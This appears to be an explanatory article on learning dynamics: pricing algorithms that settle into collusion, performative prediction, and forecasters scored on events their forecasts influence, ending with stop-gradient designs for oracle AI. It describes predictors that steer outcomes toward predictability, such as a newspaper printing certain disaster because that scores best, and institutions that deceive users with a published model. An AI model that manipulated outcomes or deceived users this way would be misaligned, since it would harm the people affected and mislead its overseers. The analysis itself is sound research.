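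The bonus keeps growing, but more slowly than the evidence. If a model predicts too many sales, the owner acts on it, sees fewer sales than predicted, and drops it. A false model that keeps fitting the data cannot predict more than its policy actually earns, and the true model predicts at least that much, so the bonus never favours the false model over the true one. This reasoning works only if the true model is among those the learner considers.

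In a game, optimism can also change what other players do. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied learners in games where all players receive the same payoff. In their climbing game, one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both get the number shown.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
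| C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Against a partner who chooses at random, C is the best action for both players, so two beginners are likely to start there and get 5. The row player then does better by switching to B, which raises the payoff to 6, and the column player follows, which raises it to 7. They then stay at B. Both would get 11 if they switched to A together, but if only one switches, both get −30.

An optimistic learner judges each action by its best possible outcome. If both players were optimistic, they would choose A, because its highest possible payoff is 11. To do this, they have to learn a value for each combination of actions, since A's average payoff is poor while the partner is exploring. Claus and Boutilier report that optimistic exploration makes the best equilibrium more likely.

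Optimism leads the shop owner to discover that a belief about customers was false. The players in the climbing game, however, may already know every payoff and correctly predict that the other will choose B. If both act as if the other will choose A, the prediction of A comes true instead.

This works because both players want the same outcome. If the two friends were both optimistic in this way, the first would go to the café hoping for 1.5, the second to the park hoping for 2, and both would get nothing. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore restricts its algorithm to no-conflict games, in which one equilibrium is best for every player, so each agent can assume that the others also prefer it. The algorithm reached the best equilibrium in a range of small games and got more reward than seven other learning algorithms across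 a varied set of games.

The stag hunt is a no-conflict game, so optimistic hunters, who judge each action by its best result, both end up hunting stag. But if hunting hare occasionally yielded ten hares by luck, they would prefer hare to stag, even if the average catch were still three.

### Pricing algorithms

The equilibrium that is best for the players may be bad for people outside the game. When firms compete on price, the firms are the players, and higher prices raise their profits at their customers' expense.

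Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that set prices with Q-learning algorithms. In the main version, each algorithm chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round's prices. The algorithms explored often at first and less over time. They could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate. Profits typically ended about 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

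High prices in such simulations can have two causes. The algorithms may have stopped exploring before finding that undercutting a rival is profitable. Their prediction that it is unprofitable would then be false, and more exploration could correct it. Abada and Lambin (2023) argued in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* that imperfect exploration can produce results that look like collusion. Alternatively, undercutting may be unprofitable because the rival retaliates, in which case testing the prediction confirms it. Calvano and colleagues observed such retaliation, which suggests that it helped keep prices high in their simulations.

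Wang and Wu show how exploration can select collusion of the second kind. They study repeated Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output.

| | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Customers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium of a single round | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
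| Highest joint profit | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |

The customers' benefit is the most they would be willing to pay minus what they do pay. Collusion raises the firms' combined profit by 4 and reduces the customers' benefit by 14.

In a single round, a firm that is supposed to produce 3 can raise its profit from 18 to 20 by producing 4. In a repeated game, the other firm can punish this. Suppose both firms respond to any deviation by producing 4 for the next two rounds and then returning to 3. The deviating firm gains 2 once, then loses 2 in each of the next two rounds. If firms choose whole-number outputs and observe each other's outputs accurately, this punishment deters deviation whenever the discount factor is above about 0.62.

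Producing 4 in every round also remains an equilibrium, but the firms explore more there because they earn less. Wang and Wu's rule selects outcomes in which the lowest profit is as high as possible, and with the punishment strategy the lowest profit can be close to 18. In every stochastically stable outcome, the lowest profit must therefore be close to 18 or higher. No firm has to aim for high joint profits, since each only explores less when its own profit is higher.

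Their theorem covers many demand and cost functions, as long as some combination of outputs gives every firm more profit than it earns in the competitive equilibrium. If firms are patient, remember enough past rounds and observe one another accurately enough, some learning parameters make every stochastically stable outcome collusive. Identical firms can come arbitrarily close to the highest profit they can all earn by producing equal amounts. A longer memory never reduces the lowest profit that firms expect in the selected outcomes, because they can still use every strategy that a shorter memory allows.

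Wang and Wu call collusion "inevitable" under these conditions, but they define it fairly weakly. An outcome is collusive if the lowest profit among the firms is higher than the lowest profit among them under competition. If two firms would earn 10 and 20 under competition, an outcome in which both earn 11 meets this definition, even though the second firm earns 9 less. This problem does not arise when the firms are identical.

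The theorem also requires all firms to use the rule with the same function f. The firms must know how profits depend on everyone's output, run their epochs together, and repeatedly restart the market to gather data about its first few rounds. Real competitors would find this hard to arrange without communicating. The algorithms in Calvano and colleagues' simulations needed much less, since they learned from their own profits and the prices they observed. Wang and Wu's theorem shows how payoff-dependent exploration can favour collusion, but it does not show that today's pricing software works this way.

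### What happens when one player does not follow the rule

Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, examine what happens to Marden, Young and Pao's rule when one player doesn't follow it. If that player always chooses at random, the others remain discontent almost all the time, and in the long run every combination of actions is equally common.

A player who never changes their action can also make the outcome worse, even if the action is good. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 0.5 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0.8 and the other player gets 0. If the first player always cooperates, the second player's payoff depends only on their own action. The rule then leads the second player to defect and get 0.8, and the total payoff falls from 1 to 0.8.

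No other completely uncoupled rule solves this problem in every game. Once one player's action is fixed, another player's payoffs may look the same in two games that require different actions. A rule that uses only the player's own payoffs cannot respond correctly in both.

A selfish player can also exploit the rule. In the same prisoner's dilemma, suppose the first player follows the rule but replaces their own payoffs with invented ones, treating 0.8 as 0.9, 0.5 as 0.02 and 0.2 as 0.01. The rule then maximises the sum of the first player's invented payoffs and the second player's true payoffs. This sum is 0.52 if both cooperate, 0.9 if only the first player defects, 0.8 if only the second does, and 0.21 if both do. The rule therefore leads the first player to defect while the second cooperates, and the first player's true payoff is 0.8. Shah and Marden use this trick to prove that, for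 every completely uncoupled rule that maximises total payoff, some player in some game has a reason to abandon it.

If both players use the trick, the sum of the invented payoffs is 0.9 when exactly one of them defects, and at most 0.04 otherwise. By symmetry, each player is the lone defector half the time, and they average 0.4 each. Both would get 0.5 if they followed the original rule. But each player does better by using the trick, getting 0.8 instead of 0.5 if the other follows the original rule, and 0.4 instead of 0 if the other uses the trick too. So although the original rule produces cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, choosing whether to follow it is another prisoner's dilemma.

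An engineer who programs every turbine in a wind farm can avoid this problem as long as none malfunctions. People or firms that choose their own algorithms cannot rely on each other to follow the rule. Shah and Marden suggest that learning rules might become more robust if players could communicate or coordinate, since a player who sees only their own payoffs cannot detect that someone else has stopped following the rule.

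## Models retrained on data they have influenced

Companies that use predictive models often follow a simpler rule than those designed for games. They collect recent data, retrain the model, deploy it, and repeat. If the predictions affect the people they are about, each model changes the data used to train the next one. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this situation in *Performative Prediction* and worked out when repeated retraining converges.

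### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D takes a model θ and returns D(θ), the distribution of the data that appear once people have responded to that model. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts a data point z. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

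PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model θ_S is the best model for the data it induces, which means that θ = θ_S minimises

E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_S).

The data in the last formula stay fixed while θ varies. Retraining a stable model on its own data therefore gives the same model.

*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) adapts a coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues to loans. The model predicts that applicants with a good credit record will repay with probability ½ + θ, and those with a poor record with probability ½ − θ. The true probabilities are ½ + (μ + sθ) and ½ − (μ + sθ), where μ is the difference that would exist without the model and s measures how strongly predictions affect repayment.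 Suppose μ and s are both 0.2 and the loss is the squared error.

Retraining then replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ, so the stable model has θ = 0.25. The performative risk is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = 1/3.

| θ | Good record: predicted and actual repayment | Poor record: predicted and actual repayment | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 70% | 50%, 30% | 0.250 |
| 0.2 | 70%, 74% | 30%, 26% | 0.194 |
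| 0.25 (stable) | 75%, 75% | 25%, 25% | 0.188 |
| 0.33 (optimal) | 83%, 77% | 17%, 23% | 0.183 |
| 0.5 | 100%, 80% | 0%, 20% | 0.200 |

The stable model's predictions are self-fulfilling, but the optimal model's are not. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the groups. This moves both repayment rates further from 50%, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict, and the gain outweighs the error. ("Forecasters scored on events their forecasts affect" examines the same incentive for probability forecasts.)

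### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove a convergence theorem that depends on three constants.

- The sensitivity s limits how much the data respond. If the parameters move by a distance Δ, the data move by at most sΔ, measured by how far one would have to shift the data points on average to turn one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how much the data affect training. If a data point moves by one unit, the gradient of the loss, which tells the training process how to change the parameters, changes by at most β.
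- The strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss. The gradient grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the best model.

If s is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting point.

Suppose the bank changes its deployed model by a distance Δ. The data then move by at most sΔ. The model that was best for the old data had a loss gradient of zero on those data, so its gradient on the new data is at most βsΔ. Since the gradient grows by at least γ per unit of distance from the new best model, the old and new best models are at most (sβ/γ)Δ apart. If sβ/γ is below 1, retraining therefore shrinks the distance between any two models by at least a fixed proportion, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model.

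In the loan example, β and γ are both 2, so sβ/γ equals 0.2 and each retraining removes 80% of the remaining distance. A bank that starts at θ = 0.2 moves to 0.24, then 0.248, then 0.2496.

### What can happen beyond the bound

Above the bound, retraining may still converge, but there may be several stable models, and the starting point may determine which one it reaches. This is the case for the bank-run map, whose slope reaches about 1.245, above the bound of 1 for squared error.

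Retraining may also cycle. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event is certain if the model gives it a probability below ½ and impossible otherwise. No stable model exists, and retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0. Low sensitivity alone does not prevent cycles. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome y equals sθ for some positive s, however small, and the loss is yθ, which has no curvature. If y is positive, retraining chooses θ = −1. This makes y negative, so the next model is θ = 1, and retraining alternates between the two forever. It reaches the stable model, θ = 0, only by starting there.

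Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier deployments as well as the latest one. The newspaper whose forecasts alternated between 0.3 and 0.7 because people acted against them shows why this might work. If it pooled the data from both forecasts, it would find an average frequency of 0.5, which is the correct forecast.

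### Several predictors at once

When several banks lend in the same market, each bank's model affects the others' data. If one bank tightens its criteria, the applicants it rejects may apply to the others. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) uses a convergence condition for this case. It requires the squares of the banks' values of sβ/γ to add up to less than 1, where γ now measures the curvature of the banks' joint problem. With four identical banks, each value has to be below ½, and with a hundred it has to be below 0.1.

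*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) shows that repeated corrections can fail to reduce error when many predictors influence one outcome. Suppose several investment funds forecast a price, and each fund lowers the price by one unit for every unit in its forecast. After each round, every fund corrects its forecast by a tenth of its error. With nine funds, the combined corrections eliminate the error in one round. With 19, they overshoot so far that the error changes sign each round without shrinking. With more than 19, the error grows.

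In Piliouras and Yu's model, the parameters stay within fixed limits, so the errors cannot grow forever, but the forecasts can become chaotic. There are then uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and move apart again. The predictors converge if they learn slowly enough relative to their combined influence, but for any fixed learning rate, adding enough predictors can produce chaos. A single predictor with enough influence can also produce it. The model has only one stable state, so chaos keeps the predictors from reaching that state but does not select among several.

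### A stable model can be the worst one

Even when retraining converges, the result may be poor. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are at most 2Ls/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. In the loan example this bound is 0.4, while the actual distance is about 0.08. In other cases the bound can be too large to be useful.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the worst model. The case can be read as a music service choosing a θ between −1 (only rock) and 1 (only jazz). Listeners' average taste z moves to 0.75θ, and the service's loss is θ²/2 − θz. Each time it retrains, the service treats z as fixed, so its best choice is θ = z. A service that starts at 1 therefore moves to 0.75, then 0.56, and converges to 0, where its loss is 0. Every other θ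 has a lower loss, and the lowest, −0.25, is at the two extremes. The sensitivity of 0.75 is below the theorem's bound of 1, so retraining is guaranteed to converge, even though it converges to the worst model.

In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, every model is stable because the average outcome always matches the model's prediction. The spread of outcomes grows with the prediction, so outcomes are easiest to predict when the model predicts zero. If the outcomes are exam scores, the optimal model therefore predicts zero for every student. That model is optimal only in the sense that it minimizes the predictor's loss, and a school would presumably prefer almost any other stable model.

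### Using trials to learn how people respond

A bank can check that a model is stable by retraining it on the data it induces. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that to confirm a model is optimal, the bank has to compare how every model would perform on the data that model would induce. This requires exploration. Trials cannot refute the stable loan model's predictions, but they can correct retraining's assumption that repayment rates do not depend on the model.

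Miller and colleagues deploy randomly chosen models and use the results to estimate the distribution map. They then use this estimate to search for the best model, without further deployments. In the loan example, two deployments are enough if the bank has plenty of data. Applicants with a good record repay 70% of the time when θ is 0 and 80% of the time when θ is 0.5. The bank can infer that μ and s are both 0.2, and calculate that the optimal θ is 1/3.

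This method assumes that the data respond linearly to the parameters. If they do, and the loss meets some conditions, the number of samples the method needs grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For general methods that only measure each trial's loss, it grows with the square of the number of parameters. In a credit-scoring simulation, this method converged after a few thousand samples, while a general method had not fully converged after a million. But the linear assumption can cause the method to miss other equilibria. If a newspaper printed bank-run forecasts of 0 and 1 and drew a straight line through the results, it would conclude that the only self-fulfilling forecast was 0.6, which is the repelling one.

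Gradient methods use past deployments to improve the model step by step. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, point out that changing a model affects its loss both directly and through the data. Ordinary retraining ignores the effect through the data. The earlier shop, which sells 10 − x units at price x, makes the same mistake if it treats its current sales as fixed. It keeps raising its price a little until the price reaches 10 and it sells nothing. This stable price is twice the optimal price of 5.

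Izzo and colleagues estimate the missing effect by comparing recent deployments. If the shop sold 6 units at a price of 4 and 5.5 at a price of 4.5, it can infer that raising the price by one unit loses one sale. At 4.5, a small increase gains revenue of 5.5 per unit of price from existing sales and loses 4.5 through lower demand, so the shop should raise its price further. The two effects balance at 5. The method requires the company to know the general form of the data's distribution, and like any local search it may stop at a model that is better than similar models but not the best overall. Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex, so that any local minimum is also the global minimum, if s is at most γ/(2β), half the bound for retraining, and the distribution map meets a further condition.

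### Ruling out models without deploying them

The method in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) does not require convexity. It uses the fact that deploying a model yields more information than pulling a bandit's arm, because the bank sees the data as well as its own loss. The bank can therefore calculate how any other model would have done on the same data. If the other model is at distance Δ from the deployed one, its true performative risk differs from this figure by at most LsΔ.

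Suppose the bank deploys the stable loan model, with θ at 0.25, and knows that s is at most 0.2. Since L is 2, another model's performative risk is at least its loss on the current data minus 0.4 times its distance from 0.25. For every θ above 0.65, this lower bound is higher than the deployed model's risk. After one deployment, the bank can therefore rule out all of those models without trying them on anyone.

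The algorithm repeats this with increasing precision. Jagadeesan and colleagues measure its cost by regret, the sum over all deployments of PR(θ) minus the lowest possible performative risk. After n deployments, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most about

√n + n^((m+1)/(m+2)) · (Ls)^(m/(m+2)).

The number m, called the zooming dimension, describes how many nearly optimal models the algorithm must tell apart, and is at most the number of parameters. If predictions have no effect on the data, s is 0 and only the √n term remains. The average regret per deployment always falls towards zero, but it may fall very slowly when s is positive. Halving the second term's contribution to the average takes eight times as many deployments if m is 1, and 4,096 times as many if m is 10. The algorithm also needs an upper limit on s in advance. If the bank sets this limit too low,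 the algorithm may rule out the optimal model.

### Choosing a model at random

A company that only wants stability can get it with far fewer deployments by choosing at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable to within δ if its average loss is at most δ higher than that of the best single model on the pooled data. Earlier work showed how to find a stable mixture in a number of deployments that is polynomial in 1/δ. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, September 2026) reduces this to about d·log(1/δ), where d is the number of parameters. If the earlier number grew as 1/δ², for example, making δ ten times smaller would multiply it by a hundred, whereas the new method would need only about 2.3d more deployments, up to logarithmic factors in d. Neither method restricts how the data respond to the model, so both work even if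 the data change abruptly.

The earlier example in which a rescue left no correct forecast shows how the method works. In that example, runs had a probability of 0.8 if the newspaper printed a forecast below 0.5, and 0.2 otherwise. The newspaper first prints 0.5 in many towns and sees runs in 20% of them. Higher forecasts would have done even worse on these data, so it next tries 0.25. It then sees runs in 80% of towns, so it looks higher. Each deployment halves the remaining range, and after seven only the forecasts between 0.492 and 0.5 are left. If the newspaper then chooses between 0.492 and 0.5 with equal probability, half of all towns have runs. The best single forecast for the pooled data is 0.5, and its average squared error is only about 0.0024 lower than the mixture's. For models with more parameters, each deployment cuts the space of models with a plane, and the computer calculates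 the mixture's weights at the end.

This example also shows that forecasts can satisfy randomised stability and look accurate on average even though each one is badly wrong about the situation it creates. Runs happen in 80% of the towns where the newspaper prints 0.492 and in 20% of those where it prints 0.5. The definition doesn't penalise these errors, because a stable mixture only has to do about as well as any one model used everywhere. Randomisation could also give two identical loan applicants different predictions.

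The guarantee has other limits. Farina and Perdomo show that even approximately stable mixtures may not exist when the loss is not convex, and that exact stability may be unattainable when it is. A stable mixture also need not have low performative risk. If sβ/γ is at most 1, the company can average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single stable model, so it does not need to randomise. Once sβ/γ exceeds 1 by a fixed margin, finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game.

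Even d·log(1/δ) deployments may be too many. Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large social media platform might deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Ignoring constants, a model with 1,000 parameters and a δ of 0.001 would need about 7,000 deployments, which would take well over a century at that rate. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

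### How accurate predictions can lead to a worse equilibrium

Predictors that aim at accuracy can also steer a whole population. In *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2024) study a game in which a group has to prevent a disaster. Suppose ten people have 10 each, and contributing costs 2. If at least five contribute, the disaster is prevented. If fewer do, then with probability 0.4 everyone loses whatever they have left. The group keeps 90 in total if exactly five people contribute and 60 on average if nobody does, and both outcomes are Nash equilibria.

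A predictor announces which of ten people will contribute, and everybody believes it. Each person contributes only if they expect exactly four others to. If the predictor names five people, those five contribute, the others don't, and the prediction comes true. If it names four, those four don't contribute, because each expects only three others to, but the remaining six do, because each thinks their contribution will be decisive. After retraining, the predictor names these six, so everyone expects at least five others to contribute, and nobody does. If the predictor starts by naming any other number of people, nobody contributes in the first round. Once nobody contributes, the predictor retrains and announces that nobody will, which is correct in every round from then on.

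If every starting number from 0 to 10 is equally likely, the group succeeds in the long run one time in eleven. Góis and colleagues prove that in large groups the chance of success falls at least as fast as 1/N, where N is the number of people. A predictor could escape the bad equilibrium by naming any five people as an experiment, but retraining for accuracy doesn't favor this, because its later predictions would be just as accurate as before.

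The theorem assumes complete trust, yes-or-no predictions and a single group in which everyone affects everyone else. Góis and colleagues also ran simulations with 20 people in a network who trusted the predictor less after it had been wrong. Predictors trained for accuracy still led to very little cooperation unless the threshold for success was low. Predictors trained for the group's welfare did better, but their predictions were less accurate, and training them required a model of how people decide. Góis and colleagues consider deliberately false predictions unethical, which counts against some of these predictors. When several predictions would come true, as in the group of ten, a predictor can choose the best one without deceiving anybody, so the objection does not apply.

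### Harm from trial deployments

Every trial deployment affects real people. In the loan example, when a trial sets θ to 0.5, applicants with a poor record receive a prediction that they have no chance of repaying. Of every 1,000 such applicants, 200 repay, compared with 250 under the stable model. Applicants with a good record gain as much as the others lose, but their gain does not help the 50 additional people who default.

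Regret does not measure this harm, because it counts only the predictor's loss. A trial with θ at 0 adds four times as much regret as a trial with θ at 0.5, yet it is better for applicants with a poor record, since 300 in 1,000 repay. An algorithm that minimises regret would therefore choose θ = 0.5, which hurts these applicants more. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that in areas such as lending, the loss function should also reflect a model's effects on people, but they leave this for future work.

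Exploration can cause irreversible harm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which makes the prediction come true. A hospital that varied these predictions at random to learn how doctors respond could therefore cause deaths.

A company could limit the harm by running trials on a small share of people, provided each person responds only to their own prediction. This would not work for traffic forecasts, where the outcome depends on what most drivers do. Trials may also need to be long. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) considers populations that adapt slowly, so that the data depend on people's earlier state as well as on the current model. If only half of the applicants' response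 appeared in the first month, a bank running a one-month trial would estimate s at 0.1 instead of 0.2. A longer trial would give a more accurate estimate but would expose more people to the experimental model.

A company can also use what it learns against the people it studied. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues analyse institutions that show people one model and make decisions with another. Suppose loan applicants respond to the model a bank publishes. If the bank publishes a model with θ at 0.5, repayment rates move to 80% and 20%, and the bank can predict them accurately with a private model that has θ at 0.3. Its loss is then 0.16, lower than the 0.183 it could achieve with one honest model. The researchers also tested institutions that included the harm of deception to users in their own objective, perhaps because they feared for their reputation. This did not protect users enough, and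 the researchers call for regulation that holds institutions accountable.

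## Forecasters scored on events their forecasts affect

A newspaper that has tried many bank-run forecasts knows roughly how its readers respond to each. If it then chooses the forecast that scores best, it will announce that a run is certain. If it instead treats the runs it observed as events its forecasts didn't affect, the same trials can lead it to print a 10% chance of a run.

### Proper scoring rules

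A scoring rule grades a forecast by what then happened. It is proper if a forecaster who thinks an event has probability q expects the best score from reporting q, and strictly proper if every other report is worse in expectation. Squared error, where lower is better, is strictly proper. If the event has probability q, a forecast of p has an expected squared error of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the forecast's inaccuracy, which is zero if p equals q. The second is the event's unpredictability, which is highest when q is ½ and zero when the outcome is certain. If an event has a 30% chance, an honest forecast of 30% has an expected loss of 0.21, and a forecast of 50% has an expected loss of 0.25. Another strictly proper score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and language models usually learn by maximising it.

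This theory assumes that forecasts do not affect events. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work leaves this assumption unstated, though McCarthy stated it in 1956. If readers respond to the forecast, q is f(p), so the forecaster influences both terms and can reduce its loss by making the event more predictable as well as by being more accurate.

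### What the best-scoring newspaper prints

The bank-run map shows how the two terms trade off.

| Forecast | True probability of a run | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 0.082 | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.054 |

The self-fulfilling forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same squared-error loss, but neither has the lowest loss. Lowering the forecast from 10% to 9% makes it wrong by about 0.6 percentage points, which adds only 0.00004 to the loss. It also makes runs rarer and therefore easier to predict, which subtracts 0.003. The best low forecast is about 3%, but a forecast of 100% has an even lower loss, 0.054, because runs then follow in 94.6% of towns.

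The newspaper can discover this by printing random forecasts, recording the average loss for each, and then printing the one with the lowest average. It would need to try each of the two best forecasts in about 800 towns to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. The winning forecast leads to runs on about 95 of every hundred banks, and the best low forecast to runs on about eight. The loss doesn't include this difference. The high forecast wins only because readers' reactions make the outcome slightly more predictable after an announcement of certain disaster than after any reassuring one.

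### How far the best score is from the truth

At any best-scoring forecast other than 0 or 1, a small change must leave the expected loss the same. For squared error this means that

p − f(p) = f′(p)·(p − ½),

where f′ is the slope of the prediction map. The forecast's error equals the slope times its distance from ½. A fixed point has no error, so it can have the best score only if it is exactly ½ or the slope there happens to be zero. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this. If nature draws a smooth prediction map at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, then with probability 1 no fixed point at which every outcome is possible has the best score. In the terms of "Models retrained on data they have influenced", the performatively optimal forecast is almost never performatively stable.

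Even when only one forecast is self-fulfilling, a forecaster can sometimes get a lower expected loss by announcing a different one. Suppose an event happens with probability f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p when the forecaster announces p. The only self-fulfilling forecast is 0.5, and repeatedly replacing the forecast with the probability it produces leads there from any start. The expected squared error at 0.5 is 0.25. If the forecaster announces 0 or 1 instead, the outcome matches the announcement 95% of the time, and the expected squared error is only 0.05.

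The equation also limits the error. If the slope of f never exceeds L in absolute value, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most L/2, or ten percentage points when L is 0.2. A straight-line map with this slope and a fixed point at 87.5% reaches the limit, because the best-scoring forecast is 100% and the true probability is then 90%. If L is below 1, the forecast is also at most L/(2 − 2L) from the only fixed point, or 12.5 percentage points in this example. For the logarithmic score, the limit on the error is about 4.5 points for the same L. Under this score, it is never worthwhile to announce certainty about an uncertain event, since the penalty for a mistake would be infinite. The score still favours high forecasts in the bank run, where the best one is about 97% and the true probability is then about 94%.

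Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear maps and found the forecast with the best quadratic score, which is equivalent to squared error, for 948 of them. The other runs took too long. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.100, which is about the error from shifting seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The distance was above 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. Real prediction maps may be less responsive than these random ones, so the simulations show that large errors are possible but not how common they would be.

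### Choosing a different scoring rule

A designer can reduce these errors by changing the scoring rule. Every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event comes from a convex function G, which gives the expected score of an honest forecast. The error of the best-scoring forecast is f′(p)·G′(p)/G″(p). If G′(p) is e^(Kp) for a constant K, the error is at most L/K, so the designer can make it as small as desired by choosing a large enough K.

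The stakes then become very uneven. If L is 1, keeping the error within five percentage points requires a K of 20, and a small mistake about an event with probability 2/3 is then penalized 28 times as heavily as the same mistake about an event with probability 1/2. Keeping the error within one point requires a K of 100, and the ratio rises to about 17 million. A learning system scored by this rule would have almost no incentive to get middling probabilities right. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the stakes vary exponentially under every rule that keeps errors this small. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the errors arbitrarily small for all maps of a given slope.

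An accurate forecaster may still prefer some fixed points to others. Since G is convex, its highest value among the fixed points is at the lowest or highest one, so no strictly proper rule favours 0.6 in the bank run. The exponential rule increases with p, so it favours high forecasts. With K at 20, the newspaper prints about 95% and the true probability is 93%, while under the mirror-image rule it prints about 8% and the true probability is 9%. A designer who knows that runs are harmful could use the scoring rule to steer the newspaper. But the designer has to know in advance which extreme is better, and the forecaster still has an incentive to influence events.

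### Forecasters that take no credit for their influence

The newspaper can also learn without comparing the scores of different forecasts. After each town, it moves its forecast a small step towards what happened, counted as 1 for a run and 0 otherwise. On average this moves the forecast towards f(p), so it can settle only at a fixed point. Ordinary machine learning works like this when it holds the observed outcome fixed and computes how a small change in the forecast would have altered the loss. Programmers call an instruction to hold something fixed in this way a stop-gradient, because the gradient is the slope that training follows.

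Suppose two newspapers receive the results of the same random announcements. If the announcements are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 49% of the towns have runs. The newspaper that minimises its loss prints 1. The stop-gradient newspaper uses only the overall rate of runs, so it prints 0.49. Runs then fall to 46%, and further corrections bring its forecast down to 0.1. If the announcements are all between 0.5 and 1 instead, about 75% of the towns have runs, and the stop-gradient newspaper ends at 0.9. The loss-minimising newspaper still prints 1.

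The two methods also differ when each newspaper explores only near its current forecast. Policy-gradient learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, tries small random variations and moves towards those that score better, so its updates reflect the forecast's effect on the outcome.

| Starting forecast | Where stop-gradient learning ends | Where policy-gradient learning ends |
|---|---|---|
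| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |

The policy-gradient newspaper's loss is highest at about 0.516, which separates its two basins. For the stop-gradient newspaper, the boundary is at 0.6.

The stop-gradient results in the table assume very small steps, for which luck averages out. If the newspaper moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards each outcome, two runs in a row take the forecast from 0.55 to above 0.6, which happens about a third of the time. Over long periods, luck affects this newspaper as it affects the readers in "How rare random errors favour one equilibrium over another", so the forecast spends more time near 0.1 than near 0.9. With another map, luck could favour the harmful forecast.

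### The case for stop-gradients

In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson give two reasons to prefer this design for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. The first is that its forecasts match its beliefs, so people can rely on them when making decisions. If people can also ensure that the only self-fulfilling forecast is a safe one, as deposit insurance might in the bank run, an honest oracle will report it. The second is that the oracle does not choose among fixed points to serve a goal. A forecaster that maximises its score favours predictable outcomes, which may be bad for people.

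A prediction market can have a similar effect. Suppose the published forecast is the average of 100 traders' forecasts, and each trader wants to minimise their own squared error. A trader who exaggerates is still scored on the full error of their own forecast, but moves the published forecast by only a hundredth as much. The error in the equation above therefore shrinks by a factor of 100. If each trader has little influence on the market's forecast, that forecast is close to a fixed point, but it could be any of the fixed points.

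Designers can undo the effect of a stop-gradient without noticing. If a company tests several training methods and keeps the one with the lowest loss after deployment, it will prefer a method that finds the forecast of 1, with a loss of 0.054, to one that finds 0.1 or 0.9, with a loss of 0.09. Its choice then depends on how forecasts influence events, which the stop-gradient in each method was meant to exclude. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) therefore proposes using only fixed data, both to train a model and to choose among its saved versions.

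### Predict-O-Matic and harmful fixed points

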